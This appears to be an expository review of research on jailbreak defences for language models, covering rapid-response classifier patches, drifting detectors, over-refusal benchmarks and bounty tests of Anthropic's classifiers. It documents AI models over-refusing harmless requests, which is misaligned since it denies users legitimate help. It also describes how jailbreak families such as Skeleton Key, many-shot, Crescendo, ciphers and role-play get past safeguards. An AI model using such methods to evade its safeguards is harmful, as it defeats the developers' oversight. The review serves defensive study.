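The model's attention patterns (how strongly it draws on each part of the prompt as it writes) differed enough between poems and prose that a simple classifier could use them to tell the two apart almost perfectly. The classifier was much worse at predicting whether a given poem would get a harmful answer. A developer could therefore probably build a filter that detects verse, but it would have trouble telling a harmful poem from a harmless one.

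## Patches learned from a handful of examples

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained their past-tense patch on 394 examples, and could produce as many as they wanted because they had discovered the attack themselves. A developer that finds an unfamiliar jailbreak in its logs may have only one example. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studies how much protection a developer can build from so few examples. Its premise is that a developer should expect its model to have jailbreaks and try to block each kind soon after it appears, because attackers have publicly broken many new defences within hours of release. Anthropic likewise introduced its 2026 classifier for Fable 5 in response to a particular reported jailbreak.

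### From one example to a thousand

The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer finds one or a few successful jailbreaks, for instance by reviewing answers that the model has already sent.
2. A language model writes about 1,000 similar jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues call this jailbreak proliferation.
3. The developer builds a defence from the observed jailbreaks, the generated ones and a set of harmless prompts.
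4. If the defence is a classifier that scores prompts, the developer sets the blocking threshold so that the system refuses about as many harmless requests as before.

In the second step, the researchers gave a large Llama 3.1 model an observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model had to summarise the jailbreak's strategy and then apply it to the new request. In the restaurant example, one retired-cook prompt about the sauce would become a thousand prompts in which retired cooks reveal wages, supplier contracts and alarm codes. Because these prompts share a trick but not a topic, a classifier trained on them has to learn the trick.

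Some of the generated jailbreaks were failures. Given a request for bomb-making instructions, the model once wrote a prompt asking for a household device that could warn neighbours of an emergency. A classifier trained on such examples might start to block harmless questions.

The threshold matters because a classifier can stop more jailbreaks by blocking more of everything. Peng and colleagues set the threshold using WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

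### Five defences against six attack families

The researchers protected GPT-4o and two small models, one each from the Llama 3 and Mistral families. They placed Llama Guard 2, a safeguard classifier from Meta that reads the user's prompt, in front of each model. They then compared five ways of updating the system.

| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Text patterns | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a search pattern for each jailbreak and revises it if it also matches harmless prompts. Any match blocks the prompt. |
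| Fine-tuned classifier | Llama Guard 2 receives further training on the jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts. |
| Embedding classifier | A small model turns each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, and a simple statistical rule separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts. |
| Classifier with examples | Llama Guard 2 keeps its weights but sees the five stored jailbreaks most similar to the new prompt. |
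| Added reminder | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a short text that the system appends to suspicious prompts to steer the model away from a harmful answer. |

For each of six attack families, the researchers gave the defences examples of one form and held back an altered form as the unseen variant.

| Attack family | Known form | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model revises the prompt until it works | Also translates words, misspells sensitive ones and inserts random characters |
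| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells it to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads a conversation gradually towards the harmful topic | Also encodes the user's messages |
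| Cipher | Uses a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Uses Morse code |

The training set, the test of known forms and the test of variants each used a different 100 requests from AdvBench, so a defence couldn't succeed by memorising the harmful topics.

### Why text patterns failed on variants

With one observed example per family, the fine-tuned classifier reduced the average attack success rate more than 240-fold on known forms and more than 15-fold on unseen variants. The text patterns also reduced it more than 15-fold on known forms, but they lost far more of their effect on the variants than the classifier did.

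A text pattern that recognises ASCII codes does not match Morse code. The fine-tuned classifier starts from a language model that already recognises many harmful requests, so a new example can change how it treats other prompts with a similar meaning or structure.

The effect of the generated examples supports this explanation. The average ASR across known forms and variants was 12% when the researchers fine-tuned the classifier on copies of the one observed jailbreak per family, and about 1.3% when they used 1,000 generated jailbreaks per family. The same change only roughly halved the ASR against text patterns and the embedding classifier. A more capable generator also helped the fine-tuned classifier, though less consistently. Replacing the weakest generator with the strongest cut the ASR by about 40%.

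These results show that a patch can cover variants of a known attack. For ciphers it may cover much of the family, since Morse code looks nothing like the training examples. But the defences had been given at least one example from every family in the test, so the benchmark provides no evidence about unseen families.

### What a rapid response depends on

The researchers chose the variants themselves, and they appear to have generated all the attacks before updating the defences, so PAIR had no chance to revise its prompts against the new classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence updates itself might design attacks to exploit it. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that two adaptive attacks got past both fixed defences it tested.

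Peng and colleagues had to adapt their many-shot jailbreak because the ordinary version never got past the classifier, Llama Guard 2. They added a claim to each message that the message was safe. Llama Guard 2 is itself a language model and tended to follow this claim as an instruction.

The developer also has to notice the first jailbreak. The benchmark assumes that a later review can identify harmful answers, but an attacker who keeps a working prompt private and uses it sparingly may escape review for a long time. Even a quick patch comes too late if a single answer can cause serious harm. Peng and colleagues consider the method better suited to misuse that requires many exchanges, because the developer then has time to interrupt it.

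The low refusal rates may understate how often the patch blocks harmless requests. The fine-tuned classifier refused only slightly more WildChat prompts than before, but it had trained on prompts from the same collection. The researchers also used a version of WildChat without inappropriate content, which probably contained few harmless questions that resemble jailbreaks.

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested patches by generating 19 harmful variants of every jailbreak that a patch should block, and ten harmless prompts that share its structure or most conspicuous words. They applied this test to four methods that change a model's internal activations as it answers. Methods that blocked most of the harmful variants could also make the model refuse many of the harmless prompts, even when its scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. They did not test fine-tuned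 classifiers, so Peng and colleagues' best defence might do better.

### A detector trained once in 2023

A patch may become less effective as attackers change their prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a small Llama model to detect jailbreaks using the first month of data, then tested it on the next nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

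They then tried retraining the detector every week. In one version, people labelled all the new prompts. In the other, the current detector labelled them, and the researchers trained the next one on those labels as if they were correct. The table gives the share of jailbreaks detected over the whole test period at two false positive rates (the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged).

| Training | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 0.1% false positives |
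|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The low false positive rates are necessary because most users aren't attackers. On a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms a day, and a 0.1% rate would mean 1,000.

The detector improved by learning from its own guesses because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's new prompts resembled the old ones closely enough for the detector to label nearly all of them correctly, and training on them taught it features that would become more common later.

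The method needs enough human-labelled data at the start and frequent retraining. With only one week of human-labelled data and a 0.3% false-positive rate, a detector that was never retrained caught 95.5% of jailbreaks. Retraining it weekly on its own labels raised this to 97.3%, but retraining every two months brought no improvement. When it was retrained every two months on human labels instead, it caught 99.6%.

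Retraining the detector only on the prompts it was least certain about, to save money, also failed. After retraining on the least certain half of the data, it detected 97.8% at the 1% false positive rate, slightly less than with no retraining. Those are the prompts it is most likely to mislabel.

The dates also make the data look more realistic than they are. Only the harmless prompts come from real conversation logs. Piet and colleagues simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks using 76 templates from a website where people voted on jailbreaks. For each day, they drew ten templates at random, favouring those with many votes or rapidly growing support, and inserted harmful requests. The other 900 came from Shen and colleagues' collection, which Piet and colleagues first relabelled by hand.

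Each of the 76 templates therefore appears about 40 times on average. A detector retrained every week would often have already seen the same template with a different request inside it. Attackers who reworded their prompts each time would probably be harder to keep up with. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector. An attacker who did could try to feed it misleading prompts so that it would train on its own mistakes.

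### Detecting an unfamiliar kind of attack

Retraining a detector on its own labels fails when a new attack looks so different that the detector labels it harmless. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second method, active monitoring, which examines what a prompt does to a model instead of how the prompt is worded.

The monitor first checks whether the model's answer was harmful. If it was, GPT-4o mini separates the suspected jailbreak wrapper from the request inside it. The monitor then puts ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, into the same wrapper and sends them to a small Mistral model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it flags the wrapper as a jailbreak.

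Testing with requests for several kinds of harm helps to separate universal jailbreaks from prompts written for a single purpose. If a long story about a robbery produces answers about robbery for all ten requests inserted into it, the story is probably determining the answers and the requests are having no effect.

At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. It did worse than the retrained detector on the main data, but much better on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that the detector had never seen. Among prompts that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 79% of those made with GCG and 51% of those made with AutoDAN, while the detector caught 14% and 10%. Many of the monitor's misses occurred because GPT-4o mini couldn't separate the request from a wrapper made partly of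 gibberish.

Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to alert human analysts. If 1,000 of a million prompts were effective jailbreaks, the monitor would find about 959 of them and wrongly flag about 9,990 harmless prompts, so more than 90% of its alerts would be false. Analysts would have a lot to read, but they could add any new attack they found to the detector's training data.

### Whether new patches undo old ones

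A neural network that learns from new data can lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a safeguard classifier that learns to block past-tense requests might start letting DAN prompts through again. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes three kinds of remedy: penalising changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, mixing old examples into the new training data, and adding new weights for new tasks.

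Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, trained a small classifier on ten attacks in sequence, including AIM, DAN, Base64 and Zulu. The classifier flags prompts that look unlike its training data and learns from them. After each update, it blocked 100% of test prompts from the attack it had just learned when it trained on all the available examples. They tested each attack only after its own update, so they can't know whether the classifier still blocked the first attack after learning the tenth, although they conclude that it remembers earlier attacks.

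They also compared two ways of updating the classifier by testing it on 640 harmful and 314 harmless prompts in ordinary English. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, gave a median F1 score of 80.0%. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged, gave 85.2%. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags):

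F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If Yang and colleagues calculated F1 for the harmful class, a classifier that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 80.3% (67.1% precision and 100% recall), so the fully fine-tuned classifier may have been flagging almost everything. The updates contained only harmful prompts, so they gave the classifier no examples of a harmless question in Zulu or inside a DAN prompt. A classifier that blocked every question in Zulu would pass the test for the Zulu attack.

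*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It describes a safeguard classifier that the security company Sangfor runs for its customers. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor updated the classifier against 15 new threats, some of them jailbreak techniques and others harmful topics it hadn't covered. The paper reports detailed results for six, in the order of the updates, as F1 scores in per cent.

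| New threat | Original classifier | Just before its update | Just after its update | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese wording | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
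| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Later updates barely weakened earlier ones, with the largest loss being about 0.6 points, for role-play. Sangfor keeps selected training examples from every earlier threat and trains each new version from the same base model on all of them. It releases a version only if that version scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. Small losses could pass this check at every update and add up, but they did not here.

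The table also shows that a patch for one threat did little against the next. Five updates for other threats raised the score for mathematical notation from 58.0 to 68.7, and the update for mathematical notation itself raised it to 97.0. Patches helped more against other attacks in the same family. After the mathematical notation update, the classifier scored 92.4 on prompts that the company had reproduced from a published attack of that kind and had not used for training.

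Sangfor's training data include harmless requests in the same form as the attack. For role-play, this cut the share of harmless prompts wrongly blocked from 66.9% to 1.7%, and the updated classifier caught slightly more of the harmful ones. A patch can therefore make a classifier less restrictive if the classifier had learned to treat a whole style of writing as suspect.

A typical update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process. The system failed against only one of the 15 threats, an attack in a language with little training data. The models that generate the examples were weak in that language, so the classifier learned from poor examples. These are the company's own results. The system handles only single requests or exchanges, so it doesn't protect against attacks that build up over a conversation.

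Other defences store attacks outside the classifier's weights. *From static to adaptive* (2025) describes a detector that keeps internal representations of past attacks and compares new prompts with them. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) periodically searches for new research papers on jailbreaks and adds a summary of each attack to its records. Adding an entry doesn't erase the old ones, so forgetting is less of a concern. But Ming and colleagues argue that such memories generalise weakly to variants. A search of published papers also can't find attacks that their users keep secret.

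### Retraining the attacker as well

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) retrained an attacker and a defender in turn. The attacker was a reasoning model that started with strategies from ten research papers. The defender was a Llama model that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 100 requests for which at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

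| Stage | ASR |
|---|---|
| Start | 55% |
| After training the attacker | 73% |
| After training the defender | 4% |
| After training the attacker again | 9% |
| After training the defender again | 7% |

The attacker's methods changed as the defender improved. Role-play and fictional scenarios made up about a quarter of its successful strategies in the first round but less than 5% in the second, when technical language and indirect questions were more common. To limit forgetting, Wang and colleagues restarted the defender from its original weights each time and trained it on the successful attacks they had collected.

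The last drop, from 9% to 7%, is a difference of two requests and could be chance. Two rounds are also too few to show whether the attacker would eventually run out of new strategies.

Wang and colleagues also tried an attack from outside the training process, which combines a fixed template with an automated search. According to a rule-based judge, it succeeded on every request before defender training, on 96% after the first round, and on 38% after the second. The first round had cut the trained attacker's success rate from 73% to 4%. The rule-based judge may overstate the danger, since a language-model judge counted most of these attacks as failures even before the training.

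## Harmless requests refused after safety training

An attack success rate doesn't show how many harmless requests a model refuses. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, is a well-documented case of over-refusal. With its original system prompt, the largest chat version treated a user's question about where to buy a can of Coke as a question about drugs and refused to answer.

### Safe questions paired with unsafe ones

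*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share words with unsafe ones. Its ten types, with 25 questions each, include words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. The researchers changed the questions as little as possible to produce 200 unsafe counterparts, for example by turning a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a person.

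A model that answers everything gets a perfect score on the safe questions but fails the unsafe ones, and refusing everything does the reverse. The safe and unsafe questions are worded almost the same, so a model has to respond to what they mean to do well on both.

Röttger and colleagues labelled the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a partial refusal if the model both refused and complied. For example, when asked about killing time at an airport, Llama 2 declined to promote harmful activities and then listed ways to pass the time.

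| Model | Safe questions: full refusal | Safe questions: partial refusal | Unsafe questions: full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B), original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B), no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% |

Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about violence in safe settings such as games. Meta dropped the prompt after an early version of the study and other criticism, which reduced refusals of safe questions but did not eliminate them. GPT-4 refused as many unsafe questions as Llama 2 did without the prompt, but far fewer safe ones, so a model can be this strict about harmful requests without refusing so many harmless ones.

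*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model of that name, gives a false refusal rate of about 0.05% on ordinary requests. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline requests that only looked harmful, including one for the recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack". Both rates rose as Meta added more safety data, but the average helpfulness score stayed about the same, so a developer checking only that score would have missed the refusals.

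### Refusals learned from harmless words

Röttger and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 learned crude rules, such as refusing whenever a question mentions killing. If "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests during refusal training, the word alone would have been a good guide to when to refuse. They couldn't check this because Meta has not published the training data.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested the idea with training data they controlled. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a question about how to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. GPT-4o also wrote versions that were increasingly different from the original.

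The researchers then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refused anything, to refuse the harmful requests. The training minimised

L = α × (error on refusals) + (1 − α) × (error on ordinary answers)

where α sets the weight of the refusals. The table gives the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only (α = 1) | Mixed training (α = 0.2) |
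|---|---|---|---|
| Training request with the harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| The same, reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

When trained only on refusals, the model refused nearly everything, so we can learn little about the effect of wording from that column. After mixed training, it refused harmless requests more often the more they resembled the harmful ones in its training data, as the hypothesis predicts. But it still refused 45% of the least similar harmless requests, so refusal had also spread well beyond the original wording.

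### The correlation across 32 models

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger test. Mixtral, an open model with few restrictions, wrote harmful requests and rewrote each one as five harmless requests that a cautious model might still refuse. Three other language models voted on whether the results were safe. The test contains 80,000 harmless requests, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three large or recent models had refused. It also has a separate set of 600 harmful requests.

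Across 32 models from eight families, those that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The correlation alone doesn't show that safety training causes over-refusal. Cautious companies may choose to refuse more of both kinds of request, and models from the same family are not independent cases. Some of the "harmless" requests may also be harmful. In an example from Cui and colleagues, 1.8% of the requests that pass the vote are harmful. At that rate, the full set would contain about 1,440 harmful requests, more than the number of requests in the hard subset, and these are the ones several models would be most likely to refuse. The researchers believe the true rate is lower, but even a few hundred harmful requests in the hard subset would raise the correlation.

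Experiments that change one model at a time are better evidence of cause. Llama 2's false refusals rose when Meta added safety data to its training, and Mistral 7B's rose when Röttger and colleagues added a safety prompt. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking models to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 refused about 35 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 55 points more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large refused about 20 points more of the harmful requests and 10 points more of the harmless ones.

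Over-refusal on the hard subset fell steeply in some model families. Llama 2 (70B) refused 96.0% of these requests, Llama 3 (70B) 37.7% and Llama 3.1 (70B) 3.0%. Part of the fall may be because Cui and colleagues selected requests that the leading models of the time refused, which favours models released later. The researchers also found that the newer Llama models answered more of the harmful requests.

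GPT-3.5 changed in a similar way. Its March 2023 snapshot refused 57.4% of the hard subset, the June snapshot 38.4%, and the January 2024 snapshot 12.7%. The January snapshot also refused only 62% of the plainly harmful requests. Yet when the model alias that Chu and colleagues were testing switched from the June snapshot to January's, almost all their jailbreaks became less successful. OpenAI had therefore made GPT-3.5 harder to jailbreak without making it refuse more ordinary requests.

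### Why patches block harmless uses of the same form

OR-Bench would probably miss harmless requests that a model refuses because it was patched against DAN prompts. Cui and colleagues told Mixtral not to use fictional framings, so the benchmark contains little or no role-play. A model that refuses every request to play a pirate could still score well on the benchmark.

GPT-3.5 refused to answer "1 + 1" inside a copied DAN prompt, which does users almost no harm. A patch does more harm when it also makes the model refuse harmless requests outside known jailbreak prompts, and whether this happens depends on the examples the developer uses to make the patch. In a collection of role-play jailbreaks, every role-play is harmful, so a model or classifier can learn to refuse all role-play, even though most people who ask for it want a game or a story.

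Harmless requests involving history, translation or security work also risk being refused. Llama 2 with its original prompt fully refused 8 of the 25 XSTest questions about historical events, even though Meta had presumably not trained it against past-tense jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 refused many harmless requests after Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense patch, and Yang and colleagues' classifier, updated only with attacks, may have refused many harmless questions in Zulu. Fable 5's classifiers blocked some defensive coding because a programmer fixing a security hole has to discuss the same flaw as an attacker exploiting it.

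Röttger and colleagues argue that some over-refusal may be worth accepting. If a model refuses to explain how to stage a massacre for a television show, scriptwriters get less help, but attackers can no longer get the explanation simply by posing as scriptwriters. That is reasonable for a few dangerous topics, but much harder to defend for role-play in general, where harmless users vastly outnumber attackers.

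### One filter and ten million conversations

Even an accurate filter can block more harmless conversations than malicious ones. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 99% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would then block 990 malicious conversations and about 50,000 harmless ones.

- Malicious conversations blocked: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
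- Harmless conversations blocked: 9,999,000 × 0.005 = 49,995
- Share of blocks that are correct: 990 / (990 + 49,995) ≈ 1.9%

The filter blocks about 50,000 harmless conversations along with 990 of the 1,000 malicious ones. If it caught all 1,000, still only about 2% of its blocks would be correct. For half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 0.01% of harmless conversations, a fiftieth of the original rate.

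The argument comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied it to software that watches for break-ins. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the event is. Axelsson concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits how well such software can perform. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the necessary false alarm rate may be unattainable in some cases.

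A false alarm from a chatbot's filter denies a user an answer, whereas one in intrusion detection takes up some of an analyst's time. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per conversation, someone who had 100 harmless conversations would have a 39% chance of at least one block, if each conversation carried that risk independently. In practice, most blocks will affect people whose work resembles an attack, such as security engineers, who may be blocked every day.

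A filter can still be useful when only 2% of its blocks are correct, depending on the harm it prevents. Interrupting 50,000 conversations might be justified if each of the 990 malicious conversations could have helped someone make a biological weapon, but not if they were attempts to get a chatbot to swear.

### Over-refusal in 2026

XSTest has become too easy for the strongest models. Cui and colleagues note that Llama 3 (70B) already answered nearly all of XSTest's safe questions in 2024. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses the company's own harmful and harmless requests, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. The harmless ones are about sensitive subjects but appropriate to answer.

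| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmful requests handled safely, Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.3% | 0.09% | 98.5% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 0.59% | 99.2% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.9% | 0.01% | 98.5% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.5% | 0.35% | 98.8% | 0.55% |

The API figures, which are for models without a system prompt, show no clear trade-off between models in handling harmful requests safely and answering harmless ones. Fable 5 refused the fewest harmless requests and handled harmful ones better than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. When Anthropic added the system prompt from its Claude.ai website, every model became safer but refused more harmless requests, although the rate of these refusals stayed below 2%.

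These rates are far below the older models' results on XSTest and OR-Bench, but the tests aren't comparable. Llama 2 also refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests, so a low rate means little unless we know how closely the requests resemble harmful ones. Anthropic measured the models without the classifiers that run in production, so customers may see more blocks than the table shows.

Over-refusal can also rise in one area while the average stays low. When Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

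### Matching harmless examples to harmful ones

The most direct remedy is to train on harmless requests that look like harmful ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta added borderline requests with helpful answers to the training data so that the model would learn the difference. This may have contributed to the fall in over-refusal from Llama 2 to Llama 3, though Meta changed much else at the same time.

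Xue and colleagues measured the effect separately. They trained the uncensored Llama 3 model to refuse harmful requests, adding to the training data either about 22,000 ordinary requests or 248 harmless requests made from the harmful ones.

| Test | Before training | With 22,000 ordinary requests | With 248 matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation, refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
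| School mathematics, refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries, refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench hard subset, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench), answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The 248 matched requests worked far better than a collection almost 90 times as large, but they had to match closely. When the researchers used versions worded less like the originals, refusals in general conversation rose back to 55–60%.

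Even with the remedy, the model still refused more than half of the OR-Bench requests, and it answered harmful requests more often. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the starting level, but this model's refusal rates all stayed above that level. Their judge identified refusals only by stock phrases, so the exact rates are uncertain. A model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems has probably learned something broader than an aversion to a few words, since such problems have little in common with requests for help with crime.

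For a developer patching a jailbreak, the matched examples would be harmless requests in the same form as the attack, like those Sangfor added for role-play.

### Moving the threshold and redrawing the boundary

A developer can also raise the score at which a classifier blocks a conversation. For the detector that Piet and colleagues never retrained, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% reduced the share of jailbreaks it caught by only 2.2 percentage points. In the example with 10 million conversations, the detector would then block about 90,000 fewer harmless conversations and miss 22 more malicious ones. The tradeoff would be worse against attackers who reword their prompts to resemble ordinary requests.

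Companies may also knowingly accept more false positives. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber capabilities. The company expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

For Opus 5, Anthropic instead changed what the classifiers are meant to block. Users may now look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is routine when writing secure software. The classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers without the source code have to look. By Anthropic's own measurements, these classifiers block significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's and catch nearly as many harmful requests.

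### Answers that don't begin with a refusal

Cui and colleagues call the choice between refusing and complying a false binary, because a model can often give a useful answer that leaves out the dangerous part. A shopkeeper who asks how people shoplift needs to know what to watch for, and a model can tell him without explaining how to defeat a particular security tag.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) changed the refusals used in training. A typical one opens with a stock apology and then explains why the request is harmful. The explanation has to fit the request, but the apology is the same whatever the topic, so a model can learn to produce it in response to a single suspicious word.

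The small models were trained on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 safety examples, and only the form of the refusals was varied. A larger Llama model judged the responses and did not count partial refusals of harmless questions as answers. The harmful requests in the table come from MaliciousInstruct, a public test set.

| Refusals in the training data | XSTest safe questions answered, Llama 3.1 / Mistral | Harmful requests answered, Llama 3.1 / Mistral |
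|---|---|---|
| Apology, then explanation | 39% / 49% | 2% / 0% |
| Explanation, then apology | 60% / 60% | 4% / 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% / 75% | 6% / 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% / 83% | 5% / 8% |

Leaving out the apology made both models answer many more safe questions, but also a few more harmful ones. Moving it to the end also helped, although the words were almost the same. On four sets of harder harmful requests, some of them jailbreaks, the average success rate was about a percentage point lower with explanations alone than with the apology. Kim and Kim tested models with 7 to 9 billion weights in their main experiments. A company with far more safety data might see a smaller effect.

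A model that tries to help with dangerous subjects can also say too much. Opus 5 responded safely to slightly fewer harmful requests than other recent Claude models, mainly because of its answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating. Anthropic found that some of these answers went beyond harm reduction, for example by giving a user with disordered eating personalized numerical targets.

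## Expert testers against classifier safeguards, 2025–2026

A developer patching a known jailbreak usually starts from examples of the attack, as Peng and colleagues did with their rapid-response classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from the topic instead, aiming to stop Anthropic's models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whatever form the request took.

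### From written rules to training data

The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary English, of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of school chemistry and restricts advice on purifying controlled chemicals. A model without refusal training writes permitted and restricted requests, and answers to them. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and puts them into known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several jailbreaks. A language model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones.

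The restaurant chain could do the same with a rule that allows general cooking tips but not the chain's own recipes. It would generate thousands of conversations in which the recipe appears in Zulu, in verse and in retired cooks' recollections, plus harmless conversations about food. A classifier trained on so many forms of the recipe should learn to recognise the recipe itself. Past attacks still help because they supply many of the forms, but an attacker who invents a new one still has to ask about the same topic.

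Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers this way. One reads the user's input. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and after every token (a word or part of a word) estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there.

### The first bounty programme

Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws, to invite 405 people to attack the system. About 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

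Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and only nine answered more than six. When the researchers counted only answers as detailed as an unrestricted model's, no report answered more than five. One report seemed to answer all ten, but a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. These counts may overstate the partial successes, because the language model that graded the answers gave points for each relevant detail, and some participants scored well with very long answers.

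Sharma and colleagues also illustrate why partial success might not be enough. The best participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all his or her reports. If a weapon takes ten steps and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer on each, the chance of getting all ten is

0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

Real steps are not independent, and an attacker could find some of the missing information elsewhere.

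The bigger problem with the result is that nobody could have sold this system. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

The researchers then built a second version with a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

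The second version cut the success rate of automated attacks seeking help with chemical weapons from 86% to below 5%. The test included 5,681 attempts built with techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data, so this is unusually good evidence that a safeguard can stop unfamiliar kinds of attack. The result may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers also used their jailbreak dataset to choose the thresholds. The prompts were also fixed, not revised in response to the classifier.

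### The 2026 successor

The first classifiers worked as a pair, one reading only the question and the other only the answer, so they could miss answers that look harmless until read with the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads both. They then built a two-stage version that uses less compute, in which a small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one.

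Participants in new bounty programmes tried to get each system to answer eight questions about weapons. The table lists a jailbreak as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Queries sent by testers | Serious jailbreaks found | Serious jailbreaks per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
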